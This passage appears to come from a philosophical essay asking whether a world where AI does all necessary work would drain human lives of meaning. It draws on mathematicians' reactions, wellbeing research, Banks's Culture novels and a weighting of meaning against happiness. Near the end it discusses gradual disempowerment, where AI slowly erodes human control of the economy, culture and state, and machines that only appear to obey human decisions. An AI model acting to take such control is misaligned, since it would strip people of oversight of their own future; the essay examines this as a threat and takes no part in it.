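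Chu's complaint is different, because a clearer proof wouldn't give her back the years of thinking. She could carry on without reading it, but she had looked forward to thinking about a question that nobody could answer. Tao observed that people can't unhear a spoiler, and even someone who avoids hearing it knows that it exists. Part of Chu's trouble is practical, since she had to rewrite a grant proposal due the following week. Under contented dependence she wouldn't need to write the proposal, but she would still know that the question had been answered.

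Zaremsky's comparison combines two losses. If the dynamite damaged the site, the world has lost fossils that a patient dig would have found. Jordana Cepelewicz, the mathematics editor of Quanta Magazine, seems to have this loss in mind when she says, in a passage The Week quotes, that people who struggle with a problem stumble on new tools and questions, whereas AI models "just skip to the end". Defector similarly argues that good conjectures are a limited resource, which mathematicians renew while trying to prove the old ones. If the company had instead removed every bone carefully and shown the diggers where to find ten more skeletons, the museum would have no reason to complain. Zaremsky might still be sorry, because he wanted to help uncover the first skeleton himself.

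### Mathematicians who see a gain

Alpöge had wanted to prove the Riemann Hypothesis since he was young, and told a television station after graduating from Harvard that it was his dream. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that he doesn't yet understand all the mathematics in his proof. In his announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he wrote that he had lost "a principal guiding light". He also wrote that he had seen the dawn of something far greater across science, and hoped everyone who loves the subject would be able to enjoy what he had seen.

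He works for the company whose model he was praising, so other mathematicians have reason to discount some of his optimism. His mention of a loss is harder to discount, and he had not been beaten to a result. Anyone who finishes a lifelong project also loses it, so some of the grief in October might have followed a human success as well. If a colleague had solved the percolation problem, Chu would have lost the same years of thinking about it, but she could then have moved to another open problem without expecting a machine to solve that one too. Since October, a young mathematician choosing a problem has to wonder whether it will still be open when she has learned enough to attempt it.

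It is also unclear how much of the proof was Alpöge's achievement. He combined two ideas that worked in a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, the mathematician Steven Strogatz called the pair "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". That seems fair, since a jockey deserves credit for winning a race but not for the horse's speed. The man who placed AlphaGo's stones on the board deserves no such credit, and someone who typed the same short prompt for thousands of problems would be closer to him than to a jockey.

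Others outside the AI companies were also hopeful. In *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, Eisenstadt and Metz report that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who checked the Riemann proof on his own computer, said it was "a day for celebration" and that he was both nervous and excited. He expects mathematicians to spend years working out how to apply the proof. James Maynard, a Fields medallist, thought it could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people properly understand it.

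Strogatz told Derek Thompson that he is exhilarated on some days and "discombobulated" on others, and that "there is enormous grief" (*I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*, Thompson 2026). In Deutschlandfunk's *Steven Strogatz* (2026), he finds much of the meaning of mathematics in working together, such as talking over a problem on a walk or standing at a blackboard for years. He would advise young people to study mathematics even if AI soon does it better in every respect, partly because schools will need people who bring human qualities to the subject.

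Much of what Strogatz describes could survive without open problems. Three friends could agree not to look up a proof and spend a year of evenings trying to find it themselves. Students already prove theorems that others proved centuries ago, and nobody tells them they are wasting their time. But students do this to learn, and many hope to discover something later. If nothing were left to discover, the friends' year would be more like a long game of Go. It might be a very good game, but Zaremsky did not think he was playing a game for four years.

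The testimony shows how meaningful mathematicians feel their lives are. On Wolf's or Metz's view, such feelings can be mistaken, whether positive or negative, so they don't settle whether mathematicians' lives now have less meaning. The collection is also probably unrepresentative, because untroubled mathematicians have little reason to write to a blog about grief, and many people spoke within days of the shock. Lee is only one case, but his feelings lasted for years, which suggests that such grief need not be brief.

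The testimony is more useful as evidence of what people valued in their work. Before October, a mathematician might have sincerely said that she wanted to know the answer. When the answer arrived, some mathematicians found that they had wanted the search, the company, or a part in the discovery at least as much. People who grew up contentedly dependent on AI might never form these wishes, and there is not yet a generation of Go players or mathematicians who never expected to be needed.

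### Whether other work is more like a game or a theorem

After AlphaGo beat him in four games, Lee could have played Go with a friend the next morning, and the result would still have been open. A theorem needs proving only once, and after that everyone who works on it is either studying the proof or deliberately ignoring it. People also want a theorem partly for itself, whereas hardly anyone cares that White won except as part of the story of a game. A number theorist wants to know whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true, and Sutherland could celebrate the proof although he hadn't found it.

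AI is harder to keep out of mathematics than out of Go. Go players who want a contest between humans only have to agree with each other. The Association for Human Mathematics asks its 752 members to pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, and it rejected OpenAI's claim that the October release advanced the subject. But members can't keep their problems open by avoiding AI themselves, because one uncooperative company can publish the answers. An advisory group of mathematicians had asked companies to stop testing their internal models on advanced problems, and OpenAI went ahead anyway.

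Suppose every company agreed to leave some conjectures alone, as governments set aside land for nature reserves. Whether this would be reasonable depends on what other people would lose by waiting, which varies greatly between kinds of work.

| Work | What people can still do after AI has done it | What others lose if AI stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A Go tournament | Play each other as before | Nothing |
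| A problem in pure mathematics | Understand the proof, or look for one without reading it | The answer, for as long as people take to find it |
| A tax return | Very little that anyone would want to do | Time and money |
| A cancer treatment | Understand how it works | Lives |

Reserving a conjecture with no known use for human mathematicians might be defensible if they would rather wait 50 years and find the proof themselves, but reserving cancer research for humans would be gravely wrong. Even with the conjecture, mathematicians who mainly want to know the answer would object, and their wishes count too.

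Most necessary work is even less like Go than pure mathematics is. Farmers, nurses, electricians and accountants do things that other people want done, and their customers would usually be glad to have them done sooner and better. The survival of chess is therefore good evidence about the future of running, choirs and gardening, which people already do largely for their own sake, but very weak evidence about the future of jobs. Mathematics is a better guide to jobs, but it makes the prospect look better than it is, because a mathematician still has something beautiful to understand after AI has proved a theorem, whereas an accountant whose tax returns are filed by AI has nothing left to do that she would choose to do in her free time.

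The accountant, on the other hand, may never have loved her work. Mathematicians usually chose their field for love and competed hard for its few jobs, so they had more fulfilment to lose than most workers do. Other people may therefore feel less grief than mathematicians do. But if useful work gives a life meaning even without fulfilment, the accountant may have lost more than a mathematician whose theorem nobody was going to use.

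Professional players also have the advantage of an audience, which most people lack. Carlsen's games matter to the many people who follow them, and his fame depends on spectators far outnumbering champions. In a world without necessary work, most people who took up Go would play for the few who knew them, as members of a Go club already do.

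## People who already live without having to work

Professional Go players and research mathematicians are few and unusually devoted. Far more people already have food and a home without working for them. Most are retired. Others have won a lottery, inherited a fortune, married someone with a good income, or are unemployed after losing work they wanted to keep.

In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) review research on people who already live without having to work and ask what it implies for an economy transformed by AI. All four authors work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in the answer, but their conclusions aren't especially convenient for an AI company. They think, for example, that a universal basic income would fall well short of making up for lost jobs.

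The review draws on studies found by searching academic databases, following up citations, and searching again to fill gaps. It gives priority to studies that follow the same people for years and to natural experiments, such as plant closures and lottery wins. It does not pool the results statistically, and it describes the selection as a matter of judgement. It covers unemployed people, retired people, lottery winners, financially dependent spouses and citizens of the Gulf States. It leaves out trials of unconditional cash, because most participants still need to work, and it doesn't cover heirs. That last omission is unfortunate, because someone who inherits enough at 20 never to need a job is more like the people living in contented dependence than a pensioner who worked for forty years is.

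Chan and colleagues distinguish several things that researchers measure as wellbeing. One is happiness, or how good or bad people feel. Another is life satisfaction, a person's judgement of how well her life meets her own standards. A third, "eudaimonic" wellbeing, includes a sense of purpose and is the closest of these measures to felt meaning. A change in someone's circumstances can affect one of them without affecting the others.

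### Losing a job against one's will

When people lose their jobs, their life satisfaction usually falls, and lost income explains only part of the fall. But their daily mood may hardly change. Unemployed people tend to feel worse than employed people during the same activities, but they spend more of the day on enjoyable ones. In several diary studies, these two differences roughly cancelled out.

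Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues (2022) studied the start of unemployment in *The Impact of Unemployment on Cognitive, Affective, and Eudaimonic Well-Being Facets*. German employees who expect to lose their jobs have to register as jobseekers in advance, so the researchers could recruit people who were still working. The 1,540 participants answered questions every month through a phone app. The researchers mainly compared 95 people who became unemployed after a mass layoff or plant closure with 166 who had faced the same risk but stayed in work.

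| What the researchers measured | How they asked about it | Immediate effect of becoming unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | Agreement with statements such as "I am satisfied with my life" | It fell |
| Mood | How happy, calm and awake people felt at six random times in a day | None found |
| Sense of purpose | A monthly questionnaire | None found |
| Meaning at a given moment | Whether the person's current activity had "a deeper meaning" | None found |

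These results need some caution. Everyone in the study already knew their job was at risk, so their sense of purpose may have dropped before the first questionnaire. A group of 95 is also too small to reveal a slight change, and only about 1% of the people the researchers invited ended up in the study.

The lack of any effect on momentary meaning is surprising. Lawes and colleagues cite a large British study in which people were about 8 percentage points less happy at work than during other activities, and diary studies in which people found work more meaningful than many other activities. These results would lead one to expect that people who stop working have happier but less meaningful days. Perhaps they fill the time with children, friends and the search for a new job, which may feel just as meaningful. If the finding holds up, people who lose their jobs suffer mainly because they judge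 that their lives have gone wrong, and less because each day feels pointless.

The harm can still be severe. Chan and colleagues describe a Danish study of plant closures in which workers who lost their jobs were 79% more likely to die in that year, and 11% more likely even twenty years later, despite Denmark's generous welfare state. A welfarist can explain why this harm is worth preventing without treating meaning as a separate value.

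Some of the harm of unemployment seems to come from other people's expectations. In a German study, unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age and counted as retired, although their income and daily routine barely changed. A wider European study found 23% less depression once people had passed the early retirement age. In Britain, unemployment harmed people less if their partners, or neighbours of the same sex, were also out of work. Nobody in contented dependence would expect anyone to have a job, so this part of the harm would probably disappear.

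Studies disagree about what makes unemployment less harmful. *Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment* (2005) combined 104 studies and found that neither the unemployment rate nor the size of unemployment benefits affected how strongly unemployment was related to mental health. The newer research in Chan and colleagues' review suggests that both matter. For instance, unemployment had a weaker link to suicide in American states with more generous benefits. The newer studies are somewhat better at separating causes, but the disagreement is a reason not to assume that unemployment would be harmless if everyone were unemployed and the state supported them.

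### Retirement and the sense of purpose

In a recent American poll that Chan and colleagues cite, 67% of respondents said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Retired people seem to manage well without them, and more than 90% of retired Americans say they are satisfied with their lives. One study that followed people through retirement found that about 70% changed very little, about 25% became less happy and then recovered, and about 5% improved. It found no group that stayed worse off, although it included only people who lived for roughly eight years after retiring.

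The findings about purpose are more mixed. Best and Hill (2020), in *What Is the Purpose in Retiring?*, surveyed 558 people in Hawaii and found that those who had fully retired had less sense of purpose than those who still worked, while those who had partly retired had as much as the workers. An earlier meta-analysis had also found that retired people report somewhat less purpose. These comparisons can't show that retirement is the cause. A failing heart may lead a man to retire and also make him feel that his life has less purpose, even if retirement itself does him good.

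*The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life* (Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans, 2021) tries to isolate the effect of retirement using data on 8,113 American adults. It relies on the financial incentives that Social Security, the American state pension, gives people to retire at certain times. These incentives change how likely people are to retire, but presumably don't affect their sense of purpose in any other way. If purpose changes along with the incentives, retirement is probably responsible.

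*Purpose in Life in Older Adults*, a systematic review, reports that researchers first confirmed that retired people in their data had less purpose than others. When Yemiscigil and colleagues analysed cause and effect, however, they found that retirement led to a sizeable increase in purpose, mainly because poorer and less educated people were leaving jobs they disliked. Chan and colleagues mention gains in this group, but in their summary they still describe a potential small drop in purpose for retired people in general. The newer result deserves more weight than their summary gives it, though it applies best to people whose decision to retire depends on incentives, and less to those who would never retire willingly or who have to stop because they are ill.

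Interviews help explain why people differ. One retired person quoted in *Technological Change in the Retirement Transition and the Implications for Cybersecurity Vulnerability* said that a nurse is a nurse even when she isn't at work, and found it "quite odd" not to be one any more. Another had disliked their job for years, was never proud of it, and lost nothing by giving it up.

This supports Nyholm and Rüther's suggestion that automation's effect on meaning depends on which tasks it takes away, but it is evidence only about felt meaning. Suppose a hospital cleaner hates her job, retires, and feels for the first time that her life has a direction. Her work may have protected thousands of patients from infection. If grim but useful work can make a life meaningful, as Metz and others think, her sense of purpose may have risen just when she lost an important source of meaning.

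Some people don't think they need a purpose once they have retired, as Best, Pfund and colleagues (2021) note in *Older Adults Place Greater Importance on a Purposeful Retirement*. On a desire theory of welfare, losing their purpose may then not make them worse off. But many retired people who take this view may feel they have already done their part, which is different from never having wanted to.

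### Choosing whether to work

Chan and colleagues think choice explains much of why retired people fare so much better than unemployed people. Between 20% and 30% of retirees say they had to stop working, for instance because of illness, redundancy or a relative who needed care. These retirees report worse physical and mental health than people who chose to retire, even when researchers allow for differences in health, income and previous jobs. Choice seems to make a similar difference to mothers. In one study, mothers who stayed at home but wanted to work were less well adjusted than any other group, including mothers who worked mainly for the money and would have preferred to be at home.

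In several American and Swedish studies, between 85% and 89% of lottery winners kept working. The average prize, in 2026 dollars, ranged from just under $400,000 in Sweden to $7.2 million in one of the American studies, and the American winners who kept their jobs had won $5.2 million on average. Winners were more likely to keep working if work was central to their identity or they found their jobs rewarding. Many Swedish winners kept their jobs but worked fewer hours or took a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time.

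These figures show that most people want something from work besides money, but not what that is. A winner might miss her colleagues, her status or her routine as much as the chance to be useful. Most 40-year-olds also couldn't retire on a prize of $400,000, and a few enormous jackpots can raise an average a great deal. The figures also don't show whether winners who kept working were happier, or had more purpose, than those who quit.

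A winner who was a nurse can also go back to a ward where patients need her, an option that people in contented dependence lack. The first generation to lose necessary work might therefore resemble people forced to retire, even if they all had plenty of money. We can learn little from studies of forced retirement about that generation's grandchildren, who would never have had such jobs to lose.

Citizens of the Gulf States come closer to being guaranteed a job, whether or not the work is needed. In 2001, most Gulf governments employed more than 60% of their countries' national workforce, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. Public employees in Arab countries report more happiness and life satisfaction than private ones, which Chan and colleagues attribute to better pay, more security and lighter workloads. An official who keeps the water supply running and one whose department exists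 mainly to give him a salary might report the same happiness in a survey, but on Wolf's account the first would have a much better claim to a meaningful working life.

### Whether happiness and felt meaning have different sources

In 2013, the psychologist Roy Baumeister and three colleagues published research in which Americans rated how happy they were and how meaningful their lives were. Kauppinen reports that the two ratings were substantially correlated but were linked to different things. People who found life easy, were healthy and could buy what they needed tended to be happier, but not to find their lives more meaningful. People who thought a lot about the past and future, or who saw themselves as givers rather than takers, tended to report more meaning but not more happiness. The same was true of people who felt that looking after children, praying or commuting reflected who they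 were.

Baumeister and his colleagues concluded that happiness comes largely from getting what one needs and wants, and felt meaning from expressing oneself, especially by benefiting others. If so, contented dependence would tend to make people happy, since life would be easy and everyone would have enough, but it would give them little felt meaning, since nobody would need much from anyone else.

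Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found a related pattern among countries in 2014. In Gallup surveys from 132 countries, people in rich countries were more satisfied with their lives, but people in poor countries were more likely to say that their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Religion explained part of this difference, since people in poor countries are also more religious, so the pattern may not show that people find more meaning where others depend on them more. *Biopsychosocial Factors That Influence the Purpose in Life among Working Adults* cites studies in which people with higher incomes had a stronger sense of purpose, so if something about rich countries weakens felt meaning, it is probably not wealth itself.

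Kauppinen objects to how Baumeister and his colleagues interpret their results. The researchers let people decide what "happy" and "meaningful" meant, and he suspects that Americans took happiness to be what he calls "smiley-face feelings". The happiness ratings did correlate most closely with feeling good. He thinks that happiness also includes deeper moods and emotions, which are harder to notice because they shape how people see everything else. An anxious woman, for example, may notice the dangers around her but not her own anxiety.

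He counts the pride, fulfilment and confidence that make up felt meaning among these emotions. He thinks it is impossible, not just unusual, for someone to be enthusiastic about work she sees as pointless. Felt meaning would then be a main part of happiness, not something to contrast with it.

Kauppinen's view fits the evidence as well as Baumeister's does, because parts of the same thing can have different causes. Best, Ogliore and colleagues (2023), in *Purpose Promotes Mental Health for Retirees*, found a moderate correlation of −0.33 between purpose and depression among 516 retired people. Statistically, differences in purpose account for about 11% of the differences in depression. Retired people with more purpose tend to be somewhat less depressed, but many with a strong sense of purpose must be nearly as depressed as those with less. This finding is compatible both with purpose being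 part of happiness and with the two being separate.

The dispute is partly about how to use the word "happiness", and settling it wouldn't change what makes people feel comfortable or proud. But it affects how a hedonist can judge contented dependence. If dependence gave people comfort but took away their pride, they would lose some good feelings, and a hedonist would have to count that as a loss of welfare unless other pleasures made up for it.

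### The jobs that AI could do

If people differ in how much purpose they find at work, it matters whether AI will take over the jobs that give them a lot of it or only a little. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) compared 417 occupations, using worker data from a survey of 2.7 million people that the pay-data company Payscale ran between 2013 and 2015. For each occupation, they averaged the share of workers satisfied with their job and the share who said their work made the world a better place. They then checked whether this score rose or fell with two estimates of the occupation's exposure to automation, one from 2013 and one from 2023.

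With the 2013 estimates, the predicted score fell from about 70% for jobs with no exposure to about 53% for the most exposed jobs, and exposure accounted for 27% of the variation among occupations. With the 2023 estimates, the predicted score rose slightly, from about 60% to about 64%, and exposure accounted for only 1% of the variation. In 2013 it looked as if machines would mainly take over jobs that people didn't much like or believe in, but by 2023 teachers and therapists seemed to be exposed too.

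Both halves of the comparison use the same survey, so it doesn't show that workers' feelings changed. Only the estimates of exposure differ. The 2013 study estimated how likely it was that computers could do a whole occupation, while the 2023 study estimated the share of an occupation's tasks for which a language model, with suitable software, could at least halve the time a person needs. A teacher who plans her lessons in half the time hasn't lost her job, and may have more time for her pupils. The rise in the second comparison is also slight, so it would be safer to say that the old pattern has disappeared than that it has reversed.

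The score also mixes satisfaction with meaning, so a high average could come mostly from pleasant jobs. The question about making the world a better place is in some ways closer to what Wolf and Metz have in mind than a question about feelings, because it concerns the work's effects. But the answer is still the worker's own opinion, and Wolf's young lawyer, who is wrong about the worth of his case, would answer yes.

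### What felt meaning can and can't show

On Wolf's and Metz's accounts, people can be as mistaken about their whole lives as the lawyer is about his job. Kauppinen agrees, for the further reason that people who worry that their lives are empty are worrying about their lives, not about the lack of a certain feeling. If they wanted only the feeling, they would welcome an injection like the one the gods gave Sisyphus. Kauppinen also points out that people can make the opposite mistake, as when a depressed doctor who saves lives every week thinks her life lacks meaning.

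It is also unclear what surveys of meaning measure. Many ask people whether their lives have meaning or purpose, and Kauppinen doubts that everyone understands this in the same way. In research by Baumeister and his colleagues, watching television, emailing and sleeping were among the activities associated with felt meaning when people thought the activities reflected who they were. Other questionnaires ask about likely *sources* of meaning, such as whether a person always considers if a choice will benefit other people. A researcher using one of these would be bound to find that generous people report more meaning, since generosity is part of the score.

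Felt meaning is still some evidence that a life has meaning. People usually know whether their children rely on them and whether their work helps anyone, so their sense of purpose often responds to real features of their lives. It is a less reliable guide to whether a life of contented dependence has meaning, because people disagree about what would make such a life meaningful.

Retired people are an imperfect guide even to how the inhabitants would feel, because they live among people who still need things from them. Volunteering seems to improve older people's sense of purpose, and in some studies an hour a week is enough to bring benefits. The benefits are greater when volunteers feel appreciated. A retired man who drives his neighbours to the hospital gives them something they would otherwise have to pay for or go without. If cars drove themselves, he could still go along to keep his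 neighbours company, and they might be glad of it, but we can't tell from existing studies how much of his sense of purpose would remain.

A retiree may also be proud of having worked for forty years. In many countries people think of retirement as earned, and Kauppinen counts pride in the past among the feelings that make up felt meaning. A generation that had never done necessary work would have to find that pride elsewhere.

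Heirs who have never worked for a living could tell us more, particularly if researchers compared those who spend their time on sport and music with those who run charities that people depend on. If the heirs who run charities felt a stronger sense of purpose, that would suggest that being needed adds something that absorbing activities don't, at least to how people feel about their lives. But even the heirs with no responsibilities would have grown up among people who work, and could take up useful work if they wanted to.

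## Iain Banks's Culture, and how large the loss would be

No society has yet existed in which nobody has to work, so the fullest pictures of one come from fiction. The best known is probably the Culture, the interstellar civilisation in a series of science fiction novels by Iain M. Banks.

### Life among the Minds

In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) explains how he meant this civilisation to work. Most of its thirty trillion people live on Orbitals, huge artificial rings that circle stars. They stay healthy for three and a half to four centuries, can switch off pain, and can release mood-changing drugs into their own blood at will. Nothing is compulsory. Vastly intelligent AIs called Minds run the starships and often the Orbitals, while machines too simple to be conscious do the factory work. Human labour has become indistinguishable from a hobby. Banks says humans on a starship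 have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

This is close to contented dependence, but the Culture has neighbours who need help. A small part of it, called Contact, studies less advanced civilisations and sometimes interferes in their history for their own good.

Contact is central to how Banks defends the Culture. He thinks people hate to feel exploited but also hate to feel useless. The Culture therefore lets people supervise machines as much as they want, and Contact's good works let everyone else feel "vicariously useful". Without those good works, he says, people would find just enjoying themselves slightly empty. He also dismisses the question of the meaning of life and concludes that "we make our own meanings, whether we like it or not".

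These claims don't fit together easily. If people make their own meanings, a citizen should be able to make one out of parties, and she wouldn't need Contact. If she does need it, either feeling useful is enough or she has to actually be useful. Susan Wolf, who thinks meaning requires active engagement, would say that a citizen who approves of Contact but takes no part in it gains hardly any meaning from it. An agent who spends ten years talking a foreign government out of a war gains much more, even if a Mind could have done it in five. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, published in The New Atlantis, suggests that the Culture may itself provide grounds for criticizing it, and its need for Contact looks like one of them.

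A welfarist would say that Banks has described a psychological need and a way to meet it. On this view, citizens who feel useful enough to be satisfied lack nothing. In contented dependence, people are satisfied even without an institution like Contact.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argues in *Amputation of Destiny* that the main problem with the Culture is that the Minds have taken over the role of main character. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Four children are the heroes of the first book, but Aslan gathers the army and defeats the witch, and he has no obvious need for the children. Yudkowsky's smaller complaints are that the citizens' games are complicated but have no lasting consequences, and that anyone who wants something asks a Mind for it instead of working out how to get it.

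Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine a world with the same health, wealth, freedom and length of life as the Culture but no Minds. If they would prefer it, they must regard the Minds as a drawback that people accept in exchange for the rest. Comfort is the same in both worlds, so it can't explain the preference. The preference might still come from disliking being outranked, which a welfarist can treat as an ordinary source of unhappiness that contented people don't have. The comparison also doesn't show how large the drawback is, because even a slight one would decide the choice when everything else is equal.

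Yudkowsky also rejects Banks's appeal to good works. He argues that either life in the Culture is good enough to justify itself, or it needs to change. Rescuing people can't give life a lasting meaning, he says, because one day there will be nobody left to rescue. That is true of humanity over thousands of years, but it doesn't make any particular rescuer's life less meaningful. A doctor's career can be full of meaning even if medicine wipes out her patients' disease a century after her death.

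He adds that people can't get meaning from roles that any Mind could instantly fill better. Udell makes a similar point in *David Udell's Shortform* about machines that leave some mathematics unexplored or some evil unresolved for people's benefit. He says that dealing with a danger isn't practical benevolence if you had to ask for the danger to be left in place.

One of Yudkowsky's remedies suggests that his complaint isn't quite about redundancy. He would prefer the first superintelligent AI to have no experiences, so that it wouldn't be a character in anyone's story. Such an AI might not overshadow people as a Mind does, but if it cured every disease, medical researchers would be just as redundant. He would also like people to grow gradually into Minds. This could solve both problems, although a reader replied to the essay that whoever got there first might make everyone else's efforts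 unnecessary.

Another reader argued that people do need the Minds, to protect them from those who seek glory through conquest. If so, the Minds may be worth having, but they, rather than people, would still be doing the important things.

### Individual lives and humanity's direction

Hardly anyone is a main character in history now. A bus driver in Lyon has no noticeable effect on where civilisation is going, but her life may still be full of meaning. When Yudkowsky writes about a lost destiny, he is mostly concerned with humanity as a whole. Humanity directs its own future if people collectively decide what their societies do, and could decide differently.

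Humanity could lose control over its future even if individual lives kept their meaning. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could slowly take away people's influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system rebelling. They compare the future of human culture to the present situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who in some ways produce more vibrant art than ever and have stronger ties between tribes, but have little influence in the states around them. An Indigenous carver's life may have as much meaning as any other artist's, even though her people can no longer decide much of their own future.

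Conversely, humanity could direct its own future while most people contribute almost nothing to it. This would happen if people voted every year on what AI should aim for, the AI always obeyed, and nobody had anything necessary to do between votes.

How much meaning people's lives would keep depends partly on how widely their actions have to matter. Udell thinks meaning requires doing something practically significant by one's own standards. He thinks people could find plenty of meaning in a world run by machines if mattering within their own small part of the culture is enough. This seems right for the bus driver, whose actions have never mattered beyond her own city, but it is less reassuring for someone who wanted to help end a war.

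Humans in the Culture may not have lost control of their future. Banks describes a politics in which anyone can call a vote on anything, and everyone affected, human or machine, has one vote. Just before a war with a people called the Idirans, ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight, and a minority declared itself neutral and broke away. But a supervising machine usually carries out the decisions, and even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when their passengers suggest a detour to see a supernova. If the machines wouldn't carry out decisions they disagreed with, humans would only appear to have control.

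The welfarist sees self-government as a protection. Rulers who don't have to answer to people tend to neglect them, so people are better off keeping power themselves. If an AI never neglected anyone, people would no longer need that protection.

A critic might reply that many people would vote for independence from a foreign power even if it governed them perfectly. But such voters may doubt that the foreigners will always govern well, or may resent being looked down on. Neither reason applies to people who are content to be dependent. Some people would still want independence, because they think a people should write its own history even if someone else would write a happier one. This wish deserves some weight, but probably not an enormous amount. Kulveit and colleagues point out that many past cultures would have found the modern Western emphasis on individuality and freedom wrong or incomprehensible,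 and the ideal of self-direction may be similarly specific to certain cultures.

### How much meaning has to weigh

Suppose we could score happiness and meaning from 0 to 100, and an average life today scores 60 for happiness and 50 for meaning. Nobody knows how to measure either this way, so the numbers only illustrate what affects how we judge the loss.

Suppose first that dependence reduces meaning from 50 to 5 but leaves happiness at 60 and the rest of people's welfare as it was. If meaning has any weight, the dependent world is worse, because nothing has improved to make up for the loss. How much worse depends on that weight. If a point of meaning is worth as much as a point of happiness, the loss equals 45 points of happiness. If it is worth a hundredth as much, the loss equals less than half a point, and slightly better meals might make up for it. A welfarist who doesn't count meaning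 as part of welfare will say that the two worlds are equally good.

But a world without poverty or disease would probably be happier than ours. Suppose happiness rises to 95 while meaning falls to 5.

| Weight of meaning | Life today (60 and 50) | Contented dependence (95 and 5) | Which is better |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| None | 60 | 95 | Dependence, by 35 |
| Half that of happiness | 85 | 97.5 | Dependence, by 12.5 |
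| Equal to happiness | 110 | 100 | Life today, by 10 |

The two are equally good when a point of meaning is worth seven ninths of a point of happiness, or about 0.78. If meaning is worth more than that, life today is better.

The result also depends heavily on the figure of 5. With equal weights, dependence is better as long as meaning stays above 15. If love, friendship, music and study keep it at 30, dependence scores higher, 125 to 110. So someone who values meaning and happiness equally could still welcome dependence if she thought people could find enough meaning outside necessary work.

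Some people will feel that no amount of happiness can make up for a life with almost no meaning. They could set a minimum for meaning, say 20, and count any life below it as worse than any life above it. Dependence would then come out worse, however much or little meaning counts above the minimum. But the rule has the strange result that a miserable life with 10 for happiness and 21 for meaning is better than a delightful one with 95 and 19. And we don't usually think that a cheerful man with severe dementia, who can no longer do much that has meaning, is worse off than someone who is wretched but useful.

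A softer rule would take off an extra point for every point by which a life falls short of the minimum. Dependence is 15 points short, so with meaning at half weight its score drops from 97.5 to 82.5, just below the 85 for life today. Under this rule, happiness can still make up for a lack of meaning, but it takes more happiness to do so when meaning is very scarce. This seems a more reasonable way to express the worry.

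Averages also don't show who gains and who loses. An average happiness of 60 might mean that half of all people are at 30 and half at 90. If everyone has 50 for meaning, and meaning and happiness count equally, dependence takes the unhappy half from 80 to 100 and the happy half from 140 to 100. Many of those who worry about losing meaning are in the happy half. Someone who thinks we should help the worst off first could favour dependence even though the average falls from 110 to 100.

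We can't easily settle the weights by asking people which life they would choose, because most people today grew up valuing usefulness, and people who grew up in dependence might give the opposite answer just as confidently. If every weight between a half and one is reasonable, there may be no answer to which world is better, just as Wolf thought there might be none about the adoptive mother.

A welfarist will use the first row of the table, where dependence is better by 35 points, unless he counts meaning as part of welfare. In that case he has to choose a weight for it, like everyone else. A gain of 35 points is very large, and a critic who relies on another row should admit that she is asking people to give it up.

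### Whether the loss would be an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe, as philosophers use the term, need not kill anyone. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) compares several definitions. Nick Bostrom's includes the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and Greaves treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent.

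In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) counts an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe and describes it as a world locked into a terrible form "with little or no value". He includes some dystopias that most of their inhabitants want, so a world could qualify even if its people were content. But a world of healthy, happy people who love their friends has little or no value only if health, happiness and friendship count for almost nothing, which hardly anyone who values meaning believes.

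Greaves considers a less dramatic test, which an event meets if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value by how much would be lost if humanity immediately and painlessly went extinct. She writes mainly about lost welfare but allows that a large enough loss of some other value could also count.

We can apply this test to the example if we assume that extinction scores zero and the number of people stays the same. If happiness and meaning have equal weight, total value falls from 110 to 100, a loss of about 9%. The loss would have been 41% if happiness had stayed at 60. For the loss to reach about 60% when happiness rises to 95, a point of meaning has to be worth five points of happiness. So contented dependence would be nearly as bad as extinction only if meaning mattered several times as much as happiness, or if there were a high and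 strict minimum for meaning.

The critic can reply that the present is the wrong comparison, because potential concerns what humanity could have become, which may be much better than life today. Perhaps AI could have cured diseases and done the dangerous jobs while people still had much to contribute, so that happiness reached 90 and meaning 60. With equal weights, that future scores 150, and dependence falls a third short of it. This argument is stronger than the comparison with the present, because someone can believe that dependence would improve on our lives and still think humanity had settled for too little. But its strength depends partly on how likely the better future was. The welfarist will compare 90 with 95 and say that humanity chose correctly.

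He might add that the Minds count too. According to *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, Ord's focus on humanity isn't meant to exclude successors to our species. Greaves likewise says it need not be a catastrophe if another species, or AI, replaces humans as the dominant species, provided the replacement is also intelligent and sentient. If the Minds live well and spend their time exploring the galaxy, much of civilisation's potential may still be fulfilled. This is a good reply to someone who worries about the universe as a whole, but it doesn't help someone who worries about human lives, because a Mind's adventures don't add meaning to a passenger's life, just as her neighbour's career doesn't.

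Kulveit and colleagues take the critic's side when they discuss the economy. They say that losing the ability to direct economic resources would be "an enormous loss of human potential" even if people's quality of life didn't fall below current levels. But they say the outcome of a similar change in culture is "not obviously bad in and of itself". Much of their concern is that people who can't steer their society also can't stop it from harming them. For instance, a state funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens.

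A welfarist can share that concern, because it is about welfare. The scenario is controversial, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises it. But if it is even fairly likely, real people who handed everything over to AI might not stay contented for long. Contented dependence excludes this danger, so it also removes the best reason for a welfarist to object.

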